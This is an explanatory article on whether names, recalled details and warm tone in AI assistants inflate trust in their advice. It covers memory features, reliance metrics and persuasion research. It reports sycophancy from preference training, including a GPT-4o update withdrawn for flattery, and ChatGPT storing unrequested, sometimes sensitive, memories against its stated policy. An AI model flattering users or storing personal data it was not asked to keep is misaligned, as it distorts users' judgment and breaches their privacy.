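# Personal touches in AI assistants and misplaced trust in their advice

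## What does it mean for a personal touch to inflate trust in AI advice?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and give advice in conversation. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. People consult them about facts, money, health and relationships, and some of the answers are wrong. Many assistants address users by name, refer to earlier conversations and write in a friendly tone. Researchers in psychology and computer science have asked whether these features lead people to trust or follow the advice more than its quality warrants.

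Take an invented user, Maria, who asks an assistant whether to put a spare £200 a month into savings or toward her credit card. A plain answer might read:

> Pay off the credit card first. It charges 22% interest, and no savings account pays anywhere near that.

The same answer with some personal touches:

> Hi Maria, lovely to hear from you again! I hope the new puppy is settling in. Pay off the credit card first. It charges 22% interest, and no savings account pays anywhere near that.

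The two answers give the same recommendation and the same reason, word for word. If one is right, so is the other, and Maria has as much reason to double-check the second as the first. A personal touch is a name, a recalled detail or a warm phrase that marks a message as meant for this user but adds nothing to the substance of the advice. It inflates trust if Maria believes the second answer more than the first, or acts on it more readily.

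An AI assistant's mention of your puppy is much weaker evidence that its advice draws on relevant information than the same remark from a doctor. A doctor who remembers your dog has perhaps also read your file, but software can insert a name or a stored fact whether or not anything relevant to the question has gone into the answer.

### Touches and tailored content

Suppose instead that the assistant has stored the fact that Maria's card charges no interest until June, and it tells her to save until then and clear the debt just before the rate jumps. This is content personalization, in which the user's situation changes what the assistant advises. The advice fits Maria better, so she is right to trust it more than a generic tip, provided the June date is still correct. *Unlikely Storyteller*, a 2026 study of medical advice written by language models, makes a similar distinction between personalization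 that helps patients weigh their options and "merely decorating advice with contextual flourishes".

Contextualization, which means explaining the same advice through the user's job, studies or interests, falls between the two. If Maria is a nurse, the assistant might tell her to think of the card as a bleed, which you stop before you top up the patient's reserves. The analogy might help her see why the advice is sound, which would justify some extra confidence, or it might only make the advice feel familiar.

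Much of this vocabulary comes from health communication. Hawkins and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health*, use "tailoring" for any method of fitting a message to its individual receiver, and divide it into personalization, feedback and content matching. Feedback tells people something about themselves. Content matching aims the message at whatever is thought to drive that person's behaviour, and is the nearest thing in the scheme to content personalization. Their "personalization" is narrower than the everyday word and covers three tactics:

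- identification, which means recognising the receiver by name or picture;
- contextualization, which frames the message in a setting that means something to the receiver;
- raising the expectation of customization, which is an open claim that the message is made to measure.

ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies*, give sample phrases for the last two: "This information is relevant to mothers" and "This information is especially designed for you." The claim in the second phrase may be false, and the phrase would look the same if it were. Maria's puppy straddles two boxes, since it both identifies her and feeds back something she once said. Warmth has no box at all, because it is a matter of tone, and a message can be warm to everybody.

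Researchers outside this scheme use the terms inconsistently, and ten Klooster and colleagues collected 28 different definitions of tailoring and 16 of personalization, some of which contradict each other. For Hawkins and colleagues, personalization means signaling that information is relevant. In persuasive system design, it means supplying relevant information, such as giving arguments for eating fruit only to people who have said they don't eat any. A claim like "personalization increases trust" could therefore describe the effect of an empty signal or of better advice, and readers have to check what the experimenters changed. Even for tailoring as a whole, Hawkins and colleagues described the results up to 2008 as "generally positive but not consistently so".

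### Trust, reliance and persuasion

The standard definitions of trust and reliance are older than chatbots. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems. They treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which means using the system or acting on what it recommends. In their model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention if nothing gets in the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Conversely, Maria may doubt the assistant but follow its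 advice anyway because it is eleven at night and she has nobody else to ask.

Persuasion is a change in someone's belief or confidence after a message. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) measured persuasion with a confidence scale and reliance with a yes-or-no decision. Measuring the two separately seems wise, since a person's confidence can drop by several points without changing their decision.

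Overreliance, in the sense that matters most for advice, means following advice that is wrong, while underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Both have bad consequences. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits.

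On this account, trust should match what the system can do. It is calibrated when it rises and falls with how often the advice is right. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See add two finer properties. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely it tracks a particular function or moment. Trust can be right on average without them. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and someone gives every answer 80% credence, they believe its mistakes as firmly as its correct answers.

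Ordinary speakers don't separate trust from reliance. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about chatbots' plausible-sounding errors. About 11% of the chatbot users among them described consciously adapting their trust to the situation. One would trust an answer completely "if it's ok to be wrong" and only 70 to 80% if it had to be correct. Taken literally, this is odd, because the chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on the stakes. Higher stakes should instead make you more certain of an answer before you act on it. The respondent was probably describing reliance and calling it trust, and any questionnaire that uses the word has the same problem.

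### How researchers measure them

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, in which participants rate their agreement with statements about the system, often from 1 to 7. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on human reliance on AI and concluded that such ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on it at the right times. Someone can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. A personal touch, such as a friendly message, might also raise the ratings because people like it, without changing their decisions.

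To measure reliance, most of these experiments (20 of the 22) had participants answer first, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Where the answer is a number, the natural measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If Maria guesses that heating a flat will cost £800 a year, the assistant estimates £1,200 and she settles on £1,000, she has moved halfway towards its estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it. The right weight depends on how good the assistant's estimate is likely to be. Moving halfway is sensible if the assistant is about as good at this as she is, but far too much if its figure is a wild guess.

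For choices between options, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two simple measures. Agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's, including those where the user would have picked the same option anyway. Switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed their decision to match the system's.

These measures compare the user's choices only with the advice, so they work even where no right answer exists. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and colleagues had 407 participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and decide whether to approve a budget that experts recommended. The participants then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and more than half of those who had first approved the budget turned against it. By design, neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer,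 so, as Yazan and colleagues point out, the result shows that the assistant influenced people's decisions but not whether it made them better or worse.

Measuring overreliance requires knowing the correct answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four informative cases. A user who starts out right and gets wrong advice can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or follow the advice (overreliance). A user who starts out wrong and gets right advice can follow it (correct AI reliance) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance). Two ratios summarise these cases. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their answer in the first situation, and relative AI reliance is how often they follow the advice in the second. A perfect user scores 1 on both, while a user who always follows the advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance.

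Both ratios require the user's initial answer, which people rarely write down before asking a chatbot. It is simpler to count how often users' answers agree with the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Some of those users will have agreed by coincidence, because they would have given the same answer without the advice. But if the experimenter randomly assigns people to a plain or a personal assistant, coincidence should be about equally common in both groups, so the difference between the groups reflects the personal touch.

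These measures work best for questions with checkable answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that traditional measures break down in open-ended conversation, where influence builds up over many turns, an answer may be half right, and advice about a relationship or a career can't be checked against a known correct answer. They suggest judging reliance by outcomes, so that a person overrelies if they use the assistant and don't get the result they wanted. This lets researchers study more kinds of reliance, but outcomes also depend on luck, so they don't always reflect the quality of the advice.

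### Why some of the advice has to be wrong

An experiment must include both correct and incorrect advice to show whether a personal touch weakens the link between trust and accuracy. Suppose people follow a friendly assistant more often. If all the advice were correct, the friendliness would seem to cure underreliance, but if all of it were wrong, the same effect would seem hazardous.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave each of 199 participants six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, three of them right and three wrong. To keep the substance constant, the researchers had a warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers, adding an opening "Amazing question!", emojis and a cheerful offer to explore further. Participants also rated how far they trusted chatbots in general. When the chatbot was right, one standard deviation more trust was associated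 with about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly. When it was wrong, the same increase was associated with about 30% lower odds. These associations nearly cancelled out when all the answers were pooled, so the pooled analysis alone would have suggested that trust made no difference. Participants filled in the trust scale after the task, so their ratings may partly reflect how it had gone.

Records of real conversations can't fill the gap. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots by whether the user went along with the answer, asked for support or disputed it. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges where there was something to check. The transcripts don't show whether those users were right to object, or whether others looked the answer up elsewhere without saying so. A low rate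 of objection could mean either that users trust the chatbot blindly or that its answers are good.

An invented example shows how much depends on the split between right and wrong advice. Users follow 75% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice from a plain assistant, and 85% and 60% from a warm one. Users who reject wrong advice find the correct answer half the time, and those who reject right advice end up with a wrong answer. The table gives the share of questions that users get right. In each sum, the first number comes from following right advice and the second from rejecting wrong advice and then finding the answer.

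| | Assistant right 80% of the time | Assistant right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 + 6 = 66% | 30 + 18 = 48% |
| Warm | 68 + 4 = 72% | 34 + 12 = 46% |

Warmth raises accuracy by six points with the good assistant but lowers it by two with the poor one. An experimenter who recorded only agreement would miss this reversal, because agreement rises with both assistants, and rises more with the poor one (from 54% to 70%) than with the good one (from 68% to 80%).

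Warmth's effects on users' accuracy cancel out only when the assistant is right half the time. When the advice is right, warmth makes users follow it 10 percentage points more often, and accuracy rises by the same amount because those users would otherwise have answered wrongly. When the advice is wrong, warmth makes users follow it 20 points more often, but accuracy falls by only 10 points because half of those users would have answered wrongly anyway.

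That figure depends heavily on who is asking, and also on the stakes. If people who reject wrong advice find the correct answer 90% of the time, as an expert might, the loss grows to 18 points and the assistant has to be right about 64% of the time before warmth does more good than harm. For the original users, if a mistake does three times as much harm on the questions the assistant gets wrong, the break-even point rises to 75%. The calculation also keeps the follow rates fixed, but people who repeatedly notice an assistant's mistakes would presumably start to follow it less.

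In both columns of the table, users of the plain assistant follow right advice 35 percentage points more often than wrong advice, while for users of the warm one the gap is 25 points. Users of the warm assistant are therefore worse at telling good advice from bad, even in the column where their accuracy is higher. The odds of following right advice are 4.5 times the odds of following wrong advice with the plain assistant and about 3.8 times with the warm one, so the smaller gap is not just a result of follow rates bunching up as they approach 100%.

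## How do AI assistants come to use names, recall details and sound warm?

A language model keeps no record of its users. It produces each reply from the text it is given, called its context, and when Maria opens a new chat, that text no longer includes her old ones. For an assistant to ask about her puppy, software has to save something from one chat and insert it into the next. Warmth requires no stored data, because it comes from how developers train the model and from standing instructions about tone.

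### How a memory feature works

Suppose Maria asks ChatGPT which insurance to buy for her new puppy. With the original memory feature, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, the model could call a tool named "bio", much as it calls a tool to generate an image, and pass it a sentence such as "User has a new puppy." The tool added the sentence to a list attached to her account. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces these steps using the chat records that users can download from OpenAI, which show each call to the tool and the message that prompted it.

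In April, Maria starts a new chat and asks about her credit card. The software adds the stored sentences to the context along with her question, and the model processes them much as if she had just typed them. The model hasn't changed, and other users get the same one.

Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, built a simple version of assistant memory for a simulation in which language models played both the users and the assistants. They gave some of the assistants five mundane facts about the user, for example that Jordan works in payroll at a hospital in Columbus, and stated that the facts came from earlier sessions, though none had taken place. Commercial memory features supply the model with much the same kind of short, labeled text. With two of the four models that played users, memory made the simulated users write more often as if the assistant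 had a mind, for instance by asking what it thought. This is a reason to test real people, who may well react differently.

Once the puppy is in the context, whether the reply mentions it depends on the model's training and instructions. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant doesn't search a user's history for every response, but looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, its 2026 announcement of a new memory system, lists three goals: to carry useful context forward, to follow the user's preferences and to keep up with the passage of time. To test the first, OpenAI asks questions that call for facts about the user and rewards the model for using those facts correctly. The goals don't include leaving out irrelevant details, unless the user has asked for that. A model tuned to do well on such tests would probably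 bring up stored details a little too often, although OpenAI may run other tests that it doesn't describe.

The sample answers in the same announcement show how closely personal touches can be combined with personalized content. One user asks what to buy for automatic flash in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what fits. With memory, it lists the user's camera, housing and flashes and recommends a compatible trigger. This is content personalization, and it is plainly more useful. Another user wants a plan for a few free days in Singapore, and the answer opens with a promise to build it around the user's "known constraints", which is close to the tactic that Hawkins and colleagues call raising the expectation of customization. The promise is true here, since the plan favours wildlife and avoids cramped restaurants, but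 a model could write the same opening for a generic itinerary.

### Facts, summaries, instructions and accounts

Saved facts are easy to inspect, but they go out of date. In OpenAI's example, someone visiting Singapore asks for a dinner recommendation, and the assistant still suggests places there long after the trip has ended. Similarly, the assistant would mislead Maria if in July it still relied on the stored fact that her card charges no interest until June.

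Summaries of past chats are meant to fix this. A background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", goes through many conversations and updates what the assistant has stored, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The process also saves details the user mentioned in passing and never asked the assistant to keep. OpenAI introduced a first version in April 2025. The programmer Simon Willison called the result a "dossier" on past interactions that ChatGPT applied to every future chat, and complained that it had unexpectedly affected an image he asked for.

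Custom instructions are different because users write them on purpose, to tell the assistant what to know and how to respond. If Maria has written "call me Maria" in her instructions, the assistant uses her name because she asked it to.

Some assistants can also draw on connected accounts. ChatGPT can use apps such as Gmail, and Gemini can use a person's YouTube history, so an assistant may mention something its user never told it. Such a detail could make the advice much better, but it could also make the assistant seem to know the user well on the basis of one email.

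### What ChatGPT had stored about its users

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users requested their own data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it. The records of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 memory entries. In the conversations where entries appeared, about one message in eleven triggered an entry.

Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user had asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. OpenAI's rules allowed it to save information that might be useful later, but the 4% figure is hard to reconcile with the company's later description of saved memories as relying on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip.

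The 96% might be slightly too high, because Dash and colleagues searched for trigger words and the ones they list are English, although nearly half of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still found that users hadn't requested over 95% of entries. Their data came from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, so the pattern isn't limited to Western users.

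Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the entries by content. It found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of them. This figure is rough, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with the model only 74% of the time. About 7% of entries held data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. Even if all 84 entries that users requested were sensitive, roughly 60 other sensitive entries were stored without a request.

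GPT-4o also found what the study calls psychological information in 52% of the entries, and the researchers agreed with it on this 93% of the time. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions, and another that a user had compared their own hair to a basket of bananas. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries concerned desires, such as preferences and goals, which an assistant would need to know to tailor its advice. One entry noted that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short. An assistant could use that fact to be more careful with this person, or merely to sound more understanding.

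The study's claim that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said rests on word overlap, the share of an entry's words that also occur in the user's history. That history included earlier memory entries, which ChatGPT had written. When entries were compared with only the user's messages in the current conversation, the overlap was 63%. Overlap is also a weak test of truth. If Maria had asked about her father's diabetes, an entry stating that Maria has diabetes would score well.

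A more informative check had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT recorded that a user liked Nirvana after the user had asked for similar bands. Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Most of what ChatGPT stored was therefore faithful to what people had told it, but such entries can still mislead. For example, Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes turned a passing mention of symptoms into a lasting diagnostic trait.

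Both teams collected their data before June 2026, when OpenAI began moving users from the list of saved facts to a summary that the background process keeps up to date. The percentages therefore describe the older system. The new one presumably creates a higher share of memories on its own, because the background process doesn't depend on requests. Users can read and correct the summary, but it may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. They can switch back to the old list where OpenAI offers the option.

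### What the assistants offer in late 2026

Someone who never opens an assistant's settings still gets whatever personal touches the defaults produce. In Claude, memory is on by default for individual users on free and paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude saves notes under separate topics while the user chats. An older version, which a few organizations still use, instead writes a summary of past chats every 24 hours. Paying users can also have Claude search old conversations, and the search appears as a step in the chat.

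Anthropic's Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns this on, and it never saves some details, including criminal history and financial account numbers. According to ChatGPT's current help page, sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

Google set Gemini to learn from past chats by default, and compared the effect to working with "a partner who's already up to speed". A wider feature called Personal Intelligence adds information from connected Google services, but it is off by default, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. Users who turn it on can switch it off for a single chat, but Google turns it on again in the next.

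ChatGPT and Claude can also run a single chat without memory. In both assistants, deleting a chat may not delete memories saved from it. ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" button, which reduces references to a detail but doesn't delete the original chat or file.

ChatGPT sometimes shows a Sources panel beneath an answer, listing past chats, files or emails that contributed to it. Maria could use this to check whether the advice about her credit card drew on what she had said about her finances or only on what she had said about her puppy. The panel may not show everything that shaped the answer, so an empty list wouldn't prove that the advice was generic.

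### Names

ChatGPT can get a user's name in two ways. The user may mention it in a chat, and Dash and colleagues found names in the stored memories of 63% of participants. If the chat history setting is on, ChatGPT may also use the name on the user's account. This could explain why it has addressed some people by name when they never told it their names.

In April 2025 NDTV reported complaints from users in that position. One developer called the habit "insanely creepy" and asked how to turn it off. Another user found it annoying, and also odd, because ChatGPT described its own work in progress as something that "Daniel" was working through. A user on OpenAI's forum asked, in a thread titled *Stop using my personal name*, whether ChatGPT would start using their credit card and phone number too.

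Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reports that users complained in September 2026 that ChatGPT was opening nearly every response with their name. OpenAI instructed the model to use names less. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in late November, users complained about the opposite. ChatGPT didn't use one user's name in six conversations, and it called another by generic pet names although it remembered the nickname they preferred. In December, Justin Bleuel of OpenAI admitted that the company had "overcorrected" and announced a fix.

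These complaints come from people annoyed enough to post, so we can't infer from them how most users feel, and they include no measure of trust. They do suggest that using a name doesn't always win people over. The reactions in 2025 suggest that it may matter whether users know how the assistant got their name, since several people who objected had never given it. The later episode also shows how easily a developer can make an assistant use names more or less often for all users at once.

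### Where the warm tone comes from

Developers usually train a chat model on human ratings after it has learned to produce text. In the standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher on those predictions. This process can make an assistant warmer even if nobody asks for warmth. If raters choose the friendlier of two equally accurate answers 55 times out of 100, friendly answers score slightly higher, and training can repeatedly push the model towards them.

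This method may also make assistants too flattering, because raters judge one pair of answers at a time, while users read hundreds. In 2025, around the time OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, Fortune quoted a commenter who guessed that flattering answers "probably win a side-by-side" but said users hate flattery when it is everywhere.

Developers can also set the tone without retraining, through a system prompt, a block of instructions they place in the context before the user's first message. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company used one in January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. In February it made the model's tone "more measured and grounded". In March it changed the tone again with a new model, GPT-5.3 Instant, in response to user feedback, and two weeks later it cut back on teasers such as "You'll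 never believe…". Because the default tone changed four times in under eight weeks, an experiment on "ChatGPT's tone" tests only a particular version, which may be replaced before the results are published.

ChatGPT users can also pick a base style, such as Friendly, which OpenAI describes as warm and chatty, or Efficient, which is concise and plain. Since December 2025, they have been able to set warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use separately to more, less or default, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. If ChatGPT's memory includes a preference for serious, professional answers, this may override the Friendly style.

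In OpenAI's sample answers, ChatGPT's style settings change the advice as well as the tone, although the company states that style guides only how ChatGPT communicates and doesn't alter what it can do. Asked for a quick piece of advice before a big presentation, the Efficient style recommends choosing one core message and repeating it throughout, while the Friendly style recommends two slow breaths and eye contact with a friendly face. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* gives sample tips for a job interview. The answer with extra warmth encourages the reader and suggests preparing a few strong stories, but only the less warm one mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics.

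A few samples can't show that the setting caused these differences, since a model may give different advice when asked the same question twice. But they do show that advice may change along with tone, so experimenters can't simply switch on a warm style and compare the results. *The Decision to Verify* avoids this problem by rewriting finished answers in a warmer tone. Someone who turns up the warmth in ChatGPT's settings gets a newly written answer, which may contain different advice.

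## Why would a personal touch persuade anyone?

Both answers give Maria the same advice, so if she is more likely to believe the one that mentions her puppy, the reason must lie in how people read messages and judge whoever sends them. Psychologists and marketing researchers studied this long before modern chatbots, using sales emails, booklets for smokers and a personality sketch taken largely from an astrology book. Some of their theories predict that a name or a kind word will make advice more persuasive, and others predict that it will put people off.

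### Careful reading and shortcuts

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route people weigh the arguments, while on the peripheral route they go by cues that take little effort to notice, such as whether the writer seems likeable. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary of the model, the central route produces lasting changes of attitude and the peripheral route temporary ones. People are more likely to rely on these cues when they don't care much about the question or can't think it through. If Maria is tired and doesn't understand how card interest works, the tone of the answer should influence her more.

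A personal touch could work by either route, with opposite effects when the advice is bad. As a cue, "Hi Maria" might make any answer feel friendly and therefore seem correct. But people also notice their own names and may read a message more closely if it seems to concern them. Closer reading should make good arguments more persuasive and poor ones less so. In that case, seeing her name would help Maria catch mistakes that she is able to recognize.

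The largest experiments on names suggest that a name persuades by getting people to read more closely. For *Personalization in Email Marketing*, Sahni, Wheeler and Chintagunta (2018) worked with three organizations to send randomly varied emails to millions of people. In the main experiment, a test-preparation company put the recipient's name in the subject line of some emails. This raised the share of recipients who opened the email from 9.05% to 10.80%, and the share who became sales leads from 0.39% to 0.51%. The share who unsubscribed fell from 1.2% to 1.0%. The company also offered some recipients a discount, and according to Chicago Booth's *Open This, [NAME]! Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work*, the discount brought in more leads only when the email included a name. That makes sense if the name got people to read the offer, but a pleasant feeling about one's own name wouldn't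 explain it.

Most of this effect probably doesn't carry over to AI assistants, because the name mainly got people to open the email, whereas someone who asks an assistant a question will read the answer anyway. If only people who opened the email could become leads, 4.3% of them did so without the name and 4.7% with it. The 4.7% may understate the effect on a given reader, since people who opened the email only because of their name were perhaps less interested in the product. A separate experiment is closer to an assistant's answer because it put the name of the recipient's employer in the body of the email. strategy+business' *We Know Who You Are Is a Profitable Pitch* reports that this also produced more leads and fewer cancellations.

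The effect may have worn off as more companies adopted the trick. In later experiments with German-language emails, putting the recipient's first name in the subject line didn't raise opening rates among university students, but using a title and surname raised them by about 12% among local and regional politicians.

### Advice that seems made for you

People who think a message was written for them may look for ways it fits, and find them. For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave the 39 students in his psychology class a questionnaire about things like their hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", most of which Forer had found in a newsstand astrology book.

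Of the 39 students, 34 rated the sketch 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. The questionnaire had contributed nothing to the sketch, yet 38 students rated it 4 or 5. Students who accepted more of the statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but not the questionnaire. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

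That last result is the most relevant to AI advice. A few accurate remarks convinced the students that the method behind them was good, and they kept this view even when other remarks were wrong. Maria might conclude from a correct remark about her puppy that the assistant is good at analysing her debts. But the statements in Forer's sketch were true of nearly everyone, so the students weren't wrong to accept them. Forer also had no comparison group, such as students who received the same sketch as a description of people in general, so the experiment can't show how much the name, or the belief that the sketch was personal, added to their ratings.

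In an experiment on what researchers call placebo tailoring, Monica Webb and two colleagues gave 240 smokers a standard booklet, a slightly personalized one or an extensively personalized one, all with identical advice about smoking. The smokers rated the booklets more highly the more personalized they looked. Their readiness to quit and their confidence that they could quit showed only trends in the same direction, which may have been due to chance.

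The follow-up, *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?* (Webb, 2005), randomly assigned 205 smokers to a standard or a highly personalized booklet. Those who got the personalized booklet were readier to quit and made more progress towards quitting. Some smokers also received a letter beforehand that praised the type of booklet they would get. The letter increased their readiness to quit and improved their ratings of the booklet, but Webb reports no effect of the letter on progress towards quitting.

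This is the best evidence from before chatbots that the mere appearance of tailoring can change what people do. The extra persuasion was welcome here because the advice to stop smoking was sound. We can't know from the booklets whether smokers would have been equally receptive to bad advice with their names on it.

Adapting the wording of a message doesn't always help, however. *Effectiveness of Message Frame-Tailoring in a Web-Based Smoking Cessation Program* (2020) tested tailored content separately from tailored phrasing, which the program matched to how strongly each smoker wanted to make their own decisions. Of the 76 smokers who quit, 30 had received tailored content only, 23 tailored content and phrasing, 12 tailored phrasing only and 11 neither. Tailored content significantly increased quitting, but tailored phrasing did not. Webb's results may have differed because her booklets were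 visibly personal, while a reader might never notice the adjusted phrasing.

### Liking and returned favours

The psychologist Robert Cialdini studied salespeople, fundraisers and marketers by working among them, and concluded that they mostly rely on six principles to persuade people. Two of these apply to personal touches, namely that people tend to say yes to those they like and tend to return favours.

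Remembering someone's name may do a little of both. In *What's in a Name?* (Howard, Gengler and Jain, 1995), people were more likely to agree to buy something from a person who had remembered their name. Forgetting the name didn't make them less likely to agree, so offence at being forgotten didn't explain the effect. Two further experiments indicated that people were more willing to buy because they took being remembered as a compliment.

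Students might also have agreed because they were afraid to refuse a professor who remembered their names. *The Name Remembrance Effect* (Howard et al., 1997) tested this by letting some students respond in private. The effect still appeared, which fits better with students feeling complimented than with their being afraid.

Remembering someone's name seems to be a compliment only if remembering is hard, so users who know that software inserts their names automatically have little reason to feel flattered. Advice also differs from a request. Maria would do a seller a favour by agreeing to buy something, but she does the assistant no favour by taking its advice to pay off her credit card. Liking the assistant and wanting to be nice to it would give her a reason to thank it or keep using it, but not to believe what it tells her about interest rates.

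### Do people treat computers like people?

Liking and reciprocity can work on users of an AI assistant only if users respond to a machine in ways they learned with people. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that everyone does this automatically and without noticing, an idea that became known as the "computers are social actors" theory. They reasoned that human brains evolved in a world where only living things showed rich social behaviour, so a computer that produces similar signals triggers the same reactions. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon later called these reactions mindless, because people apply social rules to computers while knowing that the rules don't make sense there.

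This isn't quite the same as anthropomorphism. According to Heyselaar (2023) in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Nass and colleagues reserved that word for the conscious belief that a machine has human traits. Maria might deny that her assistant has feelings and still say please to it, so a survey of what users believe about chatbots can't show whether the theory is true.

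Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, use the word "anthropomorphism" more broadly, for a two-way process in which designers build in humanlike cues and users respond by projecting human qualities onto the system. They sort the cues into four types: perceptual (a face), linguistic (a friendly tone), behavioural (adapting to the user) and cognitive (seeming to reflect). They trace the interest in linguistic cues to ELIZA, a 1966 program whose simple replies could draw strong emotional responses from users.

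#### Flattery from a computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether flattery from a computer works. Their 41 participants played a game in which the computer tried to guess an animal they were thinking of by asking yes-or-no questions. After a wrong guess, they typed in a new question to improve the program. Some then saw praise for their question. The experimenters told one group that the praise reflected their work and another that it was unrelated to their work. The second group knew the praise was empty, but they still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than people who got generic feedback. Their responses were similar to those of the group who thought the praise was sincere. But with about 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between these two groups.

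These outcomes are all feelings and ratings, but a separate experiment, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), also found a change in behaviour. People did more and better work for a computer that had helped them earlier than for a different one. This is the rule of returning favours again, though, and it concerns helping a computer rather than believing it.

Miura and Nittono came closer to measuring reliance in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. They had 72 Japanese students answer 25 two-option trivia questions. After 18 of the questions, the screen showed whether the answer was right, along with a flattering message, a critical message or no message, depending on the student's group. On the other seven, the computer suggested that the student's answer was wrong and offered another chance. The students knew that its suggestions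 weren't always correct.

The flattered students changed their answer 1.21 times out of seven on average, the criticised students 1.33 times and those who saw no messages 2.08 times. These differences may be due to chance (p = .15), but either way they don't support the idea that flattery makes people follow advice. Some students found the praise hard to believe or irritating, perhaps because they read it as sarcasm, so Miura and Nittono used plainer messages in a second experiment. Flattery then left students calmer, but didn't detectably change how much extra data they offered to enter for the computer.

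Miura and Nittono also describe an earlier quiz experiment by Lee (2008), in which an animated character flattered the players. Players found the flattering character more likeable and trustworthy, but they didn't accept more of its suggestions.

#### The replication dispute

The theory's founding experiment, which Nass and colleagues published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually judge someone more kindly when that person asks for the judgment than when a third party does. In the experiment, students used a computer that taught them facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. They rated its performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if the students were being polite to the computer that taught them.

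Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with the original scripts and 132 participants, and the average was 5.7 on both computers. The original had only ten people in each group and found a difference of about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The replication rules out a difference much larger than a third of a standard deviation in the same direction.

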